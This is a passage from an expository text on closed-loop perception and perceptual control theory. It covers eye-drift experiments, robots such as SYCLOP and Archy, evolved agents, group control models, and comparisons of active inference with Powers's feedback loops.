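The responses to edges and sudden stimuli suggest that the loop between image and drift is closed at least some of the time. A display that follows the eye can test whether perception needs that loop, because it can keep the image moving across the retina while removing the eye's control over that motion.

Nghiem and colleagues report that earlier researchers controlled how small stimuli moved on the retina. Holding the image still made acuity worse. The closed-loop hypothesis predicted that acuity would also get worse when the eye's own drift no longer determined the image's path, but acuity did not change as long as the new motion had statistics similar to those of natural drift. These results support the claim that movement matters, but count against the claim that sensation has to steer the movement, at least for seeing fine detail.

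The simulations support the same conclusion. In 36 per cent of the eyes that Nghiem and colleagues recorded, the amount of drift changed with letter size, as it might if the eye adjusted its drift in response to the image. But their model recognised letters no better with those changes than with one well-chosen amount of drift for all sizes.

Ahissar could answer that a tiny letter is too simple a test, since his hypothesis concerns loops that settle on an object over several hundred milliseconds or more. The picture fragments, which people take about two seconds to recognise, would then be a better test. An experimenter could let some people's own eye movements shift a fragment across the retina, and replay to others the image motion recorded from someone who had recognised it. If the second group recognised as many fragments as the first, that would be evidence against the closed-loop hypothesis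 for objects as well as for fine detail.

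## Robots and simulated agents built on these loops

An engineer can inspect and change every part of a robot's loop, which no experimenter can do with a rat or a person. If the robot works, its mechanism must be enough to produce the behaviour, but animals may use a different one. A child and a pocket calculator can both add 27 and 35, but taking the calculator apart would reveal little about how the child adds. Working models are more useful for answering the claim that a mechanism could never produce the behaviour.

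### A camera that settles on a contrast

Ahissar and Assa built a robot called SYCLOP ("synthetic closed-loop perceiver") to demonstrate their hypothesis that perceiving a feature is the settling of a loop that includes that feature. SYCLOP is an event camera on a motorised mount. Each pixel of an event camera sends an "on" event when the light reaching it increases and an "off" event when the light decreases. The camera sends nothing when both it and the scene are still.

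The robot faced a screen that was dark on one half and an even shade of grey on the other, and it turned only from side to side. As the camera swept across the edge, the rates of on and off events differed by an amount that depended on the contrast γ and the camera's turning speed ω:

r_on − r_off = C₁γω

A computer added up this difference over time to give a number *n*, and used *n* to control the motor:

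dn/dt = C₂(r_on − r_off) = C₁C₂γω

dω/dt = μ(1 − C₄n²)ω − n/C₃

The *C*s and μ are positive constants. In the last equation, −n/C₃ acts like a spring. The further the camera turns one way, the larger *n* becomes and the harder this term pushes the camera back. The other term speeds the camera up while *n* is small and slows it down while *n* is large. Small swings therefore grow and large ones shrink until the camera keeps repeating the same swing.

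Engineers call this a Van der Pol oscillator, and Ahissar and Assa chose it because its behaviour is well known. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Van der Pol equation*, it has a single stable cycle, which it approaches from every starting point except exact rest. Differentiating the equation for *n* and substituting the equation for ω gives

d²n/dt² − μ(1 − C₄n²)dn/dt + Ω²n = 0, where Ω² = C₁C₂γ/C₃

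If μ is small compared with Ω, the nonlinearity is weak and the camera swings almost like a pendulum, with a period of 2π/Ω. Its frequency is then proportional to Ω, which grows as √γ. Raising the contrast from 0.5 to 0.9 should multiply the frequency by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34.

If μ is large, the camera alternates between slow and sudden movement. The formula for this case in Cook (2019), *Calculating the period of Van der Pol oscillators*, gives a period of about 1.61μ/Ω². The frequency is then proportional to γ itself, and the same change in contrast multiplies it by 1.8. The table gives the predictions for a contrast of 0.9 as multiples of the values for 0.5.

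| Quantity | Weak nonlinearity | Strong nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the swing | 1.34 | 1.8 |
| Top speed of the camera | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Width of the swing | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The swing gets narrower because *n* always varies between about the same limits, and a stronger edge produces more events for each degree the camera turns.

Ahissar and Assa plot *n* against ω and get a different closed curve for each of these two contrasts, as expected from the equations. They report that the curve changes steadily in one direction as the contrast rises. They don't give values for the constants, so the expected ratio of frequencies could be anywhere from 1.34 to 1.8.

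One of the journal's reviewers thought the robot proved only that different inputs can drive an oscillator into different cycles. Ahissar and Assa replied that the robot helps readers picture what a converging loop and a steady state might look like. That is a fair defence of the robot as an illustration, but it does not show that perceiving contrast requires a loop. Dividing the first equation by C₁ω gives the contrast at any moment when the camera is moving, whatever its path and even before it settles, which is the motor-sensory open-loop scheme. SYCLOP also has no way to report the contrast, so a person has to read it from the plots.

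When the picture moved back and forth at a constant speed, the robot's camera tended to follow it smoothly at about 5 degrees a second, although nobody had designed it to do so. An edge moving at speed *V* crosses the sensor at ω − V instead of ω. When the camera and the edge move together, the events stop and *n* stops changing. At a certain value of *n*, the camera's speed stops changing too. This balance is unstable in the idealised equations, so they explain why the camera might match the edge's speed for a while, but not why it would keep doing so.

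The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Synthetic (robotic) vision* page, from Ahissar's laboratory, describes the tracking as a basic level of motion perception. It lists object and motion perception as the next steps, so contrast is the only feature for which the laboratory reports a finished model. CORDIS credits Ahissar's research project with more, counting "artificial perceivers" among its achievements.

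### A car that cannot stop and look

SYCLOP's oscillation comes from the loop itself, but in *Bio-Inspired Event-Based Visual Servoing for Ground Robots*, Mordad, Behzad and colleagues (2026) programmed the oscillation in advance. They put an event camera on a one-tenth-scale car, which drove back and forth alongside a monitor and had to stay near the centre of a pattern.

The monitor showed two patterns, one above the other. In the lower pattern, the logarithm of the brightness changed evenly from side to side, so the number of on events minus off events was proportional to the car's speed *v*. In the upper pattern, the logarithm fell in proportion to the square of the distance *x* from the centre, so this difference was proportional to *xv*. The controller used the product of the two differences, *xv*², directly, without calculating the car's position.

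As with the knifefish model, no controller can bring such a car to rest at the centre. Mordad and colleagues therefore made the car swing about 18 centimetres to either side every 1.5 seconds, and used the events to correct deviations from that motion. When they shifted the centre of the pattern by 17 centimetres, the car moved its swing to the new centre.

The car has to move to sense, but sensation only corrects a rhythm that its designers had already set. The car is therefore better evidence that sensing requires movement than that sensation must steer each sensing movement. It also works only with specially made patterns, a limitation that Mordad and colleagues acknowledge.

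*Wandering around* (2025) describes a robot in which what an event camera sees helps determine where it points next. The robot makes small movements like those of a fixating eye to find something that stands out, then turns the camera to it with a movement like a saccade and starts searching again.

### Machines built on Powers's hierarchy

Kennaway (1999), in *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT*, tested the control hierarchy on a much harder task than tracking a cursor. He simulated Archy, a six-legged robot with 18 joints, shaped roughly like a stick insect. A controller at each joint compared the joint's turning speed with a reference value and applied torque to reduce the difference.

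Six higher controllers handled the body's height, its forward and sideways position, its heading, and its tilt from front to back and from side to side. They acted only by adjusting the reference values of the joint controllers, as Powers proposed. If the body was too low, for example, the height controller changed the reference values so that all the shoulders swung down and all the elbows opened.

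Most joints took signals from several higher controllers, so correcting the tilt could disturb the height. Kennaway did not program anything to coordinate the controllers. Each one resisted the effects of the others as it would resist any other disturbance.

When Kennaway applied a changing force to the body, Archy stood still while the forces in its legs changed to match. When he turned off the height controller during a downward push, Archy dropped to the ground, and when he turned it back on, Archy stood up. It could keep its posture after losing some legs, although less well. Versions with four, eight and ten legs worked too.

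Kennaway made Archy walk by having it lift its legs and swing them forward in pairs. Suppose the two front feet each move forward by 6 centimetres. The average position of all six feet then moves forward by 2 centimetres, which leaves the body 2 centimetres behind its reference position, so the controllers push it forward. After the middle and rear pairs have done the same, the whole robot has advanced 6 centimetres.

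The order and timing of the steps were fixed, so Archy tended to wander off a straight line. Kennaway added two controllers that steered it towards a landmark. Archy then walked up and down a staircase to reach it, although it had no information about the stairs. Kennaway stressed that Archy had no model of itself or its surroundings and did no planning.

However, Kennaway had done some of the planning beforehand. Archy originally sensed its tilt relative to gravity and could not climb stairs, because a body of that shape has to tilt with the staircase. Kennaway solved this by having it sense tilt relative to a plane through its feet. Success depended on choosing the right variable to control, which the theory did not specify. He also tuned the controllers by trial and error and simplified the walking by letting each leg jump instantly to its new position.

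Kennaway later applied the architecture to several other problems, and suggested in *A Simple and Robust Hierarchical Control System for a Walking Robot* (2004) that it may have wide practical uses. *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control* (Barter and Yin, 2021) reports a four-legged robot that kept its posture and walked despite unpredictable disturbances. The robot needed no training and did not calculate which joint angles would put a foot in a given place. These robots show that a hierarchy of simple loops is enough for walking, but they do not test Yin's more specific proposals about which parts of the brain carry out this control.

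In 2020 Thomas Johnson and colleagues reported better results with a perceptual control hierarchy than with a linear quadratic regulator on a robot that balances on two wheels. The regulator, a standard engineering method, gets its settings from a mathematical model of the robot.

The two methods may be less different than they sound. Imagine a hierarchy in which an error in the robot's position *x* sets a wanted speed, an error in the speed *v* sets a wanted angle of lean, and an error in the lean θ sets a wanted rate of leaning. The last error, in the rate of leaning *q*, drives the motors. If each level multiplies its error by a constant, and *x** is the wanted position, the output is

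u = k₄[k₃(k₂(k₁(x* − x) − v) − θ) − q]

which multiplies out to

u = k₁k₂k₃k₄(x* − x) − k₂k₃k₄v − k₃k₄θ − k₄q

This is a weighted sum of the same four measurements that a linear quadratic regulator would use. For a hierarchy this simple, any difference in performance would come from how the engineers chose the weights. The hierarchy might make good weights easier to find, since an engineer can tune one level at a time, but that wouldn't be evidence of how animals balance.

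### Playing Pong without practice

In 2022 Tauseef Gulrez and Warren Mansell used a perceptual control model to play the Atari video games *Pong* and *Breakout*. In *Pong*, the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. The game is much like the pursuit tracking task, with the ball as the target and the paddle as the cursor.

Gulrez and Mansell reported that their model, without any training, did at least as well as programs trained by deep reinforcement learning and nearly as well as good human players. The best-known deep reinforcement learning program, which DeepMind described in 2015, had practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days.

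The comparison is uneven because Gulrez and Mansell had programmed their model to pick out the relevant features of the screen. DeepMind's program started with the pixels and the score, and had to learn from them that there was a ball and that hitting it improved the score. The same system also learned dozens of games, many of which require more than keeping two things aligned. Gulrez and Mansell's result still shows that some tasks are easy once a player knows what to control, which people usually learn from the instructions.

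### Agents that evolved their own loops

A designer who builds a loop into a robot already knows that the robot will use one. With artificial evolution, the designer decides less about how the agent works. A program creates many simulated agents with random connections between their artificial neurons, tests them on a task, and copies the best ones with small random changes. After many generations, researchers examine how the successful agents work.

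Randall Beer's best-known agent could only move left and right at the bottom of a simulated space, and it detected falling objects with seven distance sensors. Evolution favoured agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds. The agent that Beer analysed in 2003 first moved under the falling object and then swept back and forth past it. It then either stayed underneath to catch a circle or moved away from a diamond.

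Beer also changed the object's shape while it was falling. The agent treated the object as its new shape if he changed it early, and as its old shape if he changed it late. Between these times the outcome varied, so the agent categorised the object over the whole course of the scanning rather than at a single moment. This is similar to how Ahissar and Assa think perception works.

Pak cites work of this kind as evidence that agents can categorise objects, navigate and even communicate about things without representing them. That conclusion is reasonable for simple tasks, but telling circles from diamonds with seven sensors requires very little information, so it doesn't follow that a person can recognise a friend's face without representing it.

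To test whether such an agent needs its loop, an experimenter could force it along a path recorded with one object while presenting another, and check whether its neurons still respond differently to the two objects. This would be a better test than recording everything its sensors receive on a successful trial and playing it back. If the simulation has no random noise and the agent starts in the same state, the replay will produce exactly the same neural activity whether or not the loop mattered.

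Other simulated agents evolved to move towards a light even though their own motors interfered with their light sensors. Some of them did so without predicting this interference. An engineer might instead give such an agent an efference copy (a copy of its motor commands) to predict the interference and cancel it.

Suppose an agent's light sensors would read 8 on the left and 5 on the right, but its motors add 3 to both. The sensors then read 11 and 8. The difference is still 3, so an agent that steers by the difference can ignore the interference. An agent could also pause its motors from time to time to take a clean reading. Neither method would work for every body and task, but both show that reafference, the sensory input caused by an agent's own actions, can be harmless without a mechanism to cancel it.

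### Crowds and shared thermostats

When several agents share a space, each one's actions disturb what the others sense. In 1992 the sociologists Clark McPhail and Charles Tucker worked with Powers on a simulation of people in a crowd. Each simulated person controlled a few perceptions, such as their distance from a destination, a companion or an obstacle. When many approached the same point, they formed arcs and rings, as people do around a speaker or street performer.

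No agent in the simulation had a reference value for a ring. If every agent tries to stand 5 metres from the speaker and at least 1 metre from the next agent, about 31 fit around the circle. The next agent to arrive can't do both and has to stand further back, which starts a second row.

The simulation shows that a crowd can form a pattern without a leader or a shared plan. But the pattern alone is weak evidence of what each person controls, because other rules can produce realistic crowds too. In 1995, Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár simulated pedestrians as if forces attracted them to their destinations and repelled them from one another, and pedestrians walking in opposite directions formed lanes. Researchers would have to disturb real people in a crowd to find out what those people control.

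The sociologist Kent McClelland used Powers's equations to model several people controlling the same variable. Suppose that five people share an office, and that each has a device that can heat or cool it. If *p* is the temperature, *d* is what the temperature would be without the devices, and each person has a gain *G* and a reference value *r*, then

p = G₁(r₁ − p) + G₂(r₂ − p) + … + d

and therefore

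p = (G₁r₁ + G₂r₂ + … + d)/(1 + G₁ + G₂ + …)

The group behaves like one controller whose gain is the sum of the individual gains and whose reference value is the average of the individual reference values, weighted by gain. The table uses a gain of 10 for each person. The last column shows the total heating and cooling on the warmer day, in degrees, counting both as positive.

| People in the office | Temperature when d = 10 | Temperature when d = 0 | Total effort when d = 10 |
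|---|---|---|---|
| One who wants 20 degrees | 19.1 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Five who all want 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Five who want 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 62.0 |

Five people who disagree about the temperature keep the office much steadier than one person could, and exactly as steady as five who agree, so a thermometer wouldn't reveal the disagreement. But they use more than six times as much effort, because most of it cancels out, as it does when two systems conflict within one person.

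McClelland saw this as a possible explanation of how stable social arrangements can survive, and even depend on, continual conflict. The model also suggests that the stability would fail if each device kept increasing its output for as long as its owner was dissatisfied, because four of the five outputs would grow until they reached their limits. The equations leave out communication between the owners, and real colleagues would probably talk to each other long before that point.

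The computer scientist Roger Moore has studied when agents that control the same thing need to talk. In *PCT and Beyond* he complained that voice assistants were built on stimulus and response, since the user speaks and the system processes the words and answers. He sees conversation as people with their own intentions cooperating to make sense of things.

In 2023 Moore simulated two agents that had to find a path across a flat area together, with each able to move along only one of the area's two dimensions. They often succeeded without communicating, because they shared a goal and could both see their distance from it. They failed when the path contained a dead end from which every small step led further from the goal. To get out, at least one agent had to change its reference value temporarily, and the two had to coordinate the timing. Moore suggested that coordinating such changes is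 the purpose of communication in cooperative tasks. This is plausible for two people carrying a sofa around a corner, but people also talk to share information that only one of them has.

### Finding another person by touch

People can also form a loop with each other through a very simple sense of touch. In an experiment that Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009, two blindfolded people in separate places each used a mouse to move along the same invisible line, whose ends joined up. A device touched each person's finger whenever that person met something on the line.

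Each person could meet the other person, a stationary decoy, or a moving decoy that copied the other person's movements from a fixed distance away. The other person felt nothing through the moving decoy. All three felt the same to the finger, and people had to click the mouse whenever they thought they had met the other person.

| What the person met | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to touches |
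|---|---|---|---|
| The other person | 52.2% | 65.9% | 1.26 |
| The moving decoy | 15.2% | 23.0% | 1.51 |
| The stationary decoy | 32.7% | 11.0% | 0.34 |

Most clicks were correct, even though neither person alone seemed able to tell the other from the moving decoy. After a given touch, people were no more likely to click for the other person than for the decoy. They clicked on each other more often because they met each other more often. When two people meet, both feel it and turn back to look for what they touched, so they keep meeting. When one of them meets the decoy, the other feels nothing and moves on, taking the decoy along.

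In 2008, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka evolved pairs of simulated agents for the same task. The agents found each other and avoided the moving decoys but had more trouble with the stationary ones. Two agents that sweep back and forth past each other receive touches at regular intervals, much as they would from a stationary object.

The successful agents used how long each touch lasted to tell a partner from a stationary object. An agent moving at 20 units a second takes 0.2 seconds to pass a stationary object 4 units wide, but only 0.1 seconds to pass a partner of the same width moving towards it at the same speed. People might use this cue as well. An experiment could test this by changing the width of the stationary decoy and checking whether people start mistaking it for another person.

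The 2009 results depend partly on what the experimenters asked people to do. Tom Froese and colleagues later told pairs to help each other as a team. In 2014 they reported that people were more clearly aware of the other person when both had clicked correctly. If that finding is right, people may sometimes recognise their partner individually as well as benefiting from how the pair interacts.

Froese's unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has been repeating the experiment while recording electrical activity from both people's brains. OIST's *ECSU updates (May 2026)* (2026) reports that the team registered its plan in advance and finished collecting data on 30 April 2026. An analyst who does not know which condition is which will lead the analysis. The recordings may show whether the two people's brain activity becomes related when they meet, but touching each other at the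 same moment would produce some related activity even if neither recognised the other.

### Does artificial perception need closed loops?

In *Closed-loop perception*, Ahissar, Assa and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial intelligence is still limited in interpreting real-world data because most artificial perception is open-loop. They recommend building closed loops and using event-based processing, which responds to changes instead of handling complete images at fixed intervals.

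Their description fits a program that names what is in a photograph, but it is a much poorer fit for machines that move. A driverless taxi's camera images affect how it steers, and its steering changes what the cameras record next. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Some of these robots have a camera on the wrist, so the same arm both moves and senses, as in an MSM-loop.

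The loops in these robots vary greatly in speed. A robot running π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, typically carries out about half a second of planned movement before the network uses a new image. The network's loop is open during that time, although controllers in the joints keep making corrections. Helix, which the company Figure introduced in 2025, updates a robot's movements 200 times a second. For comparison, a rat's whisker changes its movement about 18 milliseconds after touching something. Robot builders had therefore begun to follow the first recommendation before Ahissar and colleagues made it, mainly because robots drop things when they can't correct their movements.

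The second recommendation has had less effect, and most of these machines still use ordinary cameras. Mordad and colleagues credit event cameras with timing accurate to microseconds, freedom from motion blur and much less data to process, all of which help a fast robot. But an event camera that stops moving in a still room sends nothing, so a robot that uses one has to keep moving or have another sensor.

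Neither trend shows that a closed loop improves perception itself, as opposed to action. In 2022 Alexander Rivkind, Ahissar and others tested part of this idea with a neural network trained to recognise small pictures. Reducing the pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 made the network far less accurate. It regained most of the lost accuracy when the low-resolution sensor moved in tiny steps and the network could combine successive views. This is evidence that movement helps recognition. However, the sensor's path did not depend on the images the network had received, so the experiment did not test whether using those images to guide the movement helps.

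Some AI models choose their next view based on what they have already seen. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, can crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while answering a question about it. If the writing on a distant sign is too small to read, the model can enlarge that part and look again. This is a closed loop without a moving sense organ, and it helps the model find details it missed at first. But the model has only the stored picture, so it can't see what is behind the sign, whereas a robot could drive around and look.

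## Whether such loops need prediction or an internal model

The simulated robot Archy climbed a staircase without a model of the stairs or of its own legs. Most current theories of human movement hold that the brain uses such a model to compensate for slow and noisy nerve signals. Powers's followers think the model is unnecessary because a feedback loop already does this work.

### Three accounts of a car on a hill

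Suppose a driver wants to do 100 km/h and the road begins to climb. In PCT, the driver perceives that the speed has dropped to 95, and the error makes the foot press harder. The same loop would correct for a headwind or a heavy trailer. It has to act in the right direction, strongly enough and without too much delay, but it does not have to identify or predict the disturbance.

Optimal feedback control, which Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan applied to human movement in 2002, adds a forward model that predicts the car's speed from an efference copy of the command to the foot. An estimator combines this prediction with what the driver sees. If the predicted speed is 96, the observed speed is 94 and both are equally reliable, the estimate is 95. If the visual information is out of date, the model estimates what has happened since. The controller then chooses the push that keeps a combined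 measure low, such as the squared error in speed plus the effort.

Engineers need a model to calculate the weights of a linear quadratic regulator like the balancing robot's, but the finished regulator does not use it. An estimator, by contrast, runs its model the whole time the machine is working.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed the third account, active inference. In this account, the brain has a generative model, a set of assumptions about how hidden causes, such as the slope of the road, produce sensory input. The model includes the driver's goal as an expectation that the car is doing 100. When sensory input doesn't match this expectation, the driver can revise the estimate of the speed or press the pedal until the expectation comes true.

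The word "prediction" causes confusion because it need not mean a forecast. In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston use it for whatever the model leads the brain to expect from the senses, often at the present moment. Powers did not deny that people can forecast, since his theory includes memory and imagination. The dispute is over whether keeping a car at 100 km/h, or an arm on course, depends on an internal model.

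### From free energy to a feedback loop

In active inference, perceiving and acting both reduce free energy, an upper bound on surprisal. Surprisal measures how improbable the current sensations are under the agent's model. With some simplifying assumptions, free energy becomes a sum of squared errors, each weighted by its precision, which is the confidence the agent places in that signal.

A pared-down version for the car needs only the sensed speed *y*, the driver's estimate *μ* and the expected speed *η*:

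F = ½[w₁(y − μ)² + w₂(μ − η)²]

Here *w*₁ is the precision of the sensed speed and *w*₂ is the precision of the expectation. Perception changes *μ* to make *F* smaller, and settles at a weighted average:

μ = (w₁y + w₂η)/(w₁ + w₂)

Action makes *F* smaller by changing *y*. If pressing the pedal raises the speed one for one, the pedal position *a* changes at the rate

da/dt = w₁(μ − y)

Suppose that the estimate settles much faster than the foot moves. Putting the first result into the second then gives

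da/dt = [w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂)](η − y)

Apart from the delay, this is the integrator from the tracking experiments, do/dt = k(r − p). The expected speed is the reference value r, and the two precisions together set the gain k. The table shows what happens when the driver senses 90 km/h and expects 100.

| Precision of sensed speed | Precision of expectation | Estimated speed | Rate of pedal change |
|---|---|---|---|
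| 1 | 1 | 95 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 91 | 9 |

The estimates in the last two rows differ by 8 km/h, yet the pedal moves at the same rate, so the accuracy of the estimate makes no difference to this loop. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) reports a similar result in a fuller simulation, in which an agent had to push a block to a target. The agent's estimates of the block's position and speed were very inaccurate, but the block still reached the target because the agent's model included an imaginary spring that pulled the block there.

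In *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) worked out the case where the agent also senses the car's acceleration and how fast that acceleration is changing. The action then depends on the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Engineers call this proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and more than 90 per cent of industrial controllers use it or a version without the derivative term.

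To get this result, Baltieri and Buckley had to build two false assumptions into the agent's model. It treats the car as settling at the target speed almost at once, and the pedal as changing speed and acceleration by equal amounts. In their car simulation, which used the version without the derivative term, the model also left out an external force applied after 150 seconds, but the car soon returned to its target of 10 km/h. A generative model can therefore be wrong about nearly everything except the goal and the direction of an action's effect, both of which Powers's loops also need.

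Parr and colleagues derive Powers's 1960 control unit from their own equations as the limiting case in which the body responds so quickly that the sensed signal depends directly on the action. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) gives another limiting case, a controller with only proportional and integral terms, and notes a similarity to linear quadratic Gaussian control, the standard combination of a regulator and an estimator.

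### What active inference adds

Powers's equations leave the gain to be fitted or tuned. In active inference the gain is a precision, so an agent can adjust it by the same rule that governs everything else. Baltieri and Buckley tried this on 20 simulated cars that started with poor settings. After the adjustment, a disturbance caused less total deviation from the target speed, but the cars' speed fluctuated more because a more responsive controller reacts more to sensor noise. The agents could also approach a new target speed gradually while still correcting quickly for wind, which is hard to do with a simple PID controller.

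Active inference's larger addition to PCT is planning. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes an agent that simulates the possible consequences of each available action. The agent scores each action by how much it would like the results and how much it would learn, then acts and corrects its beliefs with what it senses. A driver who is unsure of the way might take a small detour to read a signpost. PCT has a program level that could carry this out, but its basic equations don't explain why the information would be worth the detour.

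An agent that plans like this depends on its model in a way that the cruise controller does not. If the model put the signpost on the wrong road, the driver would go the wrong way. The reduction to a feedback loop therefore shows that simple control is a special case of active inference, but it does not show how much animal behaviour goes beyond that case.

### Compatible theories or rivals?

Parr and colleagues consider active inference and perceptual control theory "largely compatible". In their account of movement, the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signal each muscle should send back at each moment. A reflex compares the prediction with the actual signal and contracts the muscle until the two match. Powers and his colleagues had proposed in 1960 that the brain sends the spinal loops goals instead of forces, so the two theories describe nearly the same anatomy in different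 terms. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) applies the active inference account to the eyes.

Both theories also do without an inverse model, which works backwards from a desired result to the commands that would produce it. Parr and colleagues regard this as the main difference between active inference and optimal control. But the claim that optimal control uses an inverse model fits some older theories of motor control better than Todorov and Jordan's, in which the controller responds to its current estimate without calculating a whole series of commands in advance.

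Parr and colleagues' medical evidence doesn't favour either vocabulary. Damage to the pathways from the brain to the spinal cord makes reflexes brisker, which they attribute to too much precision. An engineer would call it too much gain. In their simulations, an agent that overestimates how smoothly its sensory signals vary produces slow oscillations like those of people with cerebellar damage. Wiener explained a similar tremor by excessive feedback. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to show that patients misjudge the smoothness of a signal and that this error predicts the size of their tremor.

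The theories differ on what travels up the nervous system. In Powers's hierarchy, perceptual signals go up and each level calculates its own error. In most versions of active inference, predictions go down and mainly errors come up. Parr and colleagues point out that the primary motor cortex has few cells in layer IV, where such errors are thought to arrive, and suggest that the spinal reflexes have usually removed the error already. PCT could explain the same anatomy by supposing that perceptual signals arrive by another route. A better test would compare the signals reaching the brain from an arm held comfortably in two positions. If the signals are errors, they should be near zero in both positions, but if they are perceptual signals, they should differ. The experimenter would need to know which pathway to record from, because under both theories the brain can register where the arm is.

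Warren Mansell, Tauseef Gulrez and Max Landman are among those who reject the compatible view. Their paper *The prediction illusion*, in *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences* 62:101488 (2025), proposes that observers can mistake the mechanisms of perceptual control for prediction.

A control loop can easily appear to predict without doing so. A heater with a derivative term may come on while the room is still warm enough, because it responds to how fast the temperature is falling. A fielder can reach the place where a ball will land by controlling how its image moves now. A typist's finger may start toward the next key early because a higher system has already changed the finger's reference value, without any forecast of what the screen will show.

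An observer can therefore mistake control for prediction. The examples don't show that people never predict, since a fielder who calculated where the ball would land might run much the same path.

### The governor that seems to infer

James Watt's steam-engine governor has become the standard test case for whether a controller has a model. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can respond intelligently to its surroundings without computing anything or representing them.

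Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, redescribed the Watt governor as an active inference agent. In their version, the governor observes the angle of its own arms, expects a certain angle and works the valve to reduce the difference. Under suitable assumptions, the equations for this imaginary agent match the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

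One of those assumptions shows how little the match means. To make the equations agree, they set the governor's precision, which stands for its "confidence" in its senses, equal to a constant of the engine divided by the inertia of its flywheel. This "confidence" therefore depends on physical properties such as the flywheel's weight and shape. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They conclude that the generative model is part of the scientist's description of the governor, and that it would be a mistake to look for it in the balls and levers.

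The governor does not hold the engine's speed perfectly constant. In one set of equations for it, the settled speed is proportional to one over the square root of the load, so a load 10 per cent heavier leaves the engine running about 5 per cent slower. The arms also hang lower, so someone who knew the machine could read the load from their angle, but the lower position is just how the arms open the valve further.

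The blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly argues that thermostats are easier to understand as feedback systems than as agents that make their predictions come true. This is a fair objection to using active inference for thermostats, but a weaker one to using it for planning, where the feedback description leaves something out.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests a way to distinguish being a model from having one. The governor can be described as a model of the engine, whereas a brain may have a model that it uses. Researchers can reasonably suppose that a system has a model if doing so leads to new predictions they can test.

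### Following a target that repeats

People follow an unpredictable target with a noticeable lag, but keep up much better with one that swings regularly back and forth. Many researchers take this as a sign that the brain has learned the pattern. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that a moving target appears further ahead than it really is. If *T* is the target's position and *V* its speed, the person tries to keep the cursor level with

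T + bV

where *b* is a constant number of seconds. In the earlier tracking example, the loop had a gain of 5 per second, so its cursor stayed 0.4 cm behind a target moving at 2 cm/s. With *b* at 0.2 seconds, the target appears 0.4 cm further ahead and the lag disappears.

Parker and colleagues fitted models with and without this bias to data from 28 people, trying 60 values for the delay in the loop. With regular targets, the biased model fitted better at delays longer than 120 milliseconds. With irregular targets, it fitted better only at delays longer than 300 milliseconds. They concluded that people control the target's extrapolated position when it moves regularly and its position without extrapolation when it does not.

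Is adding the velocity a prediction? In a loop with no delay, it need not be. With *b* equal to 1/k, the equation for the hand becomes

do/dt = k(T − o) + V

and a cursor that starts on the target stays there however the target moves. The hand simply copies the target's current speed. In a real loop, that speed is out of date, and the hand acts as though the target were still moving the same way.

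This assumption fails when the target reverses. If the target is moving at 2 cm/s and the delay is 0.2 seconds, the biased cursor, which was level with the target, carries on for 0.4 cm while the target moves back 0.4 cm, so the error reaches 0.8 cm. The unbiased cursor was 0.4 cm behind, so its error at that moment is only 0.4 cm. *Predictive Coding with Neural Transmission Delays* counts such extrapolation as prediction, and describes how the brain would go on extrapolating "into a future that never comes to pass" until signals of the change arrived. Parr and colleagues also use velocity and acceleration to project a short way ahead. So Parker and colleagues' model does predict, but only by extrapolating the target's present motion, and it contains no record of the pattern.

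The model also doesn't explain what determines when people use the target's velocity, since irregular targets have a velocity too. People may use it only once they have noticed that the target is regular, in which case they have learned something about its pattern. Or velocity may be harder to perceive when it keeps changing.

### When feedback arrives too late

Hans Blom, a designer of control systems, put the engineer's case to Powers in an email discussion published in *Closed Loop* (Blom, Powers and colleagues, 1993). His first example was a spaceship that has to reach Mars as fast as possible. It should accelerate at full thrust to the halfway point, then turn round and brake at full thrust. Nothing is adjusted for most of the journey, and success depends on when the ship turns.

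Feedback could also choose when the ship turns, even though the manoeuvre looks like control by a plan. If we ignore gravity and assume the engine gives a constant acceleration *a*, a ship travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 10 kilometres a second and 10 metres per second squared, that is 5,000 kilometres. The ship could compare this with the distance left and turn when the two are equal, even if something had slowed it on the way. It would still need the right value for its own braking power, and that single number is a model of a kind. If the number were too high, the ship would turn too late and overshoot.

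Blom's second example was a high jumper. Engineers had found that real jumpers do not perform the mathematically best jump, partly because signals from the joints would arrive too late to prevent an injury. Powers recognised this as the old complaint that feedback is too slow, and replied that its speed is "just right" to explain what people do. He argued that a jumper controls the sensed acceleration until take-off, and learns from practice which sensations lead to a high jump.

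Blom then asked how a jumper who sets a personal record could have been following a reference value for a jump they had never experienced. He ruled out an imagined reference as untestable. Powers's theory allows memories to combine into new goals, but Blom's objection shows how little this explains. A jumper may also aim for a harder push, which needs no memory of the result. In either case, the jumper has learned how a sensation at take-off relates to the height reached half a second later, when it is too late to correct the jump. This learned relation serves as a forward model, even if the jumper never uses it to simulate a jump.

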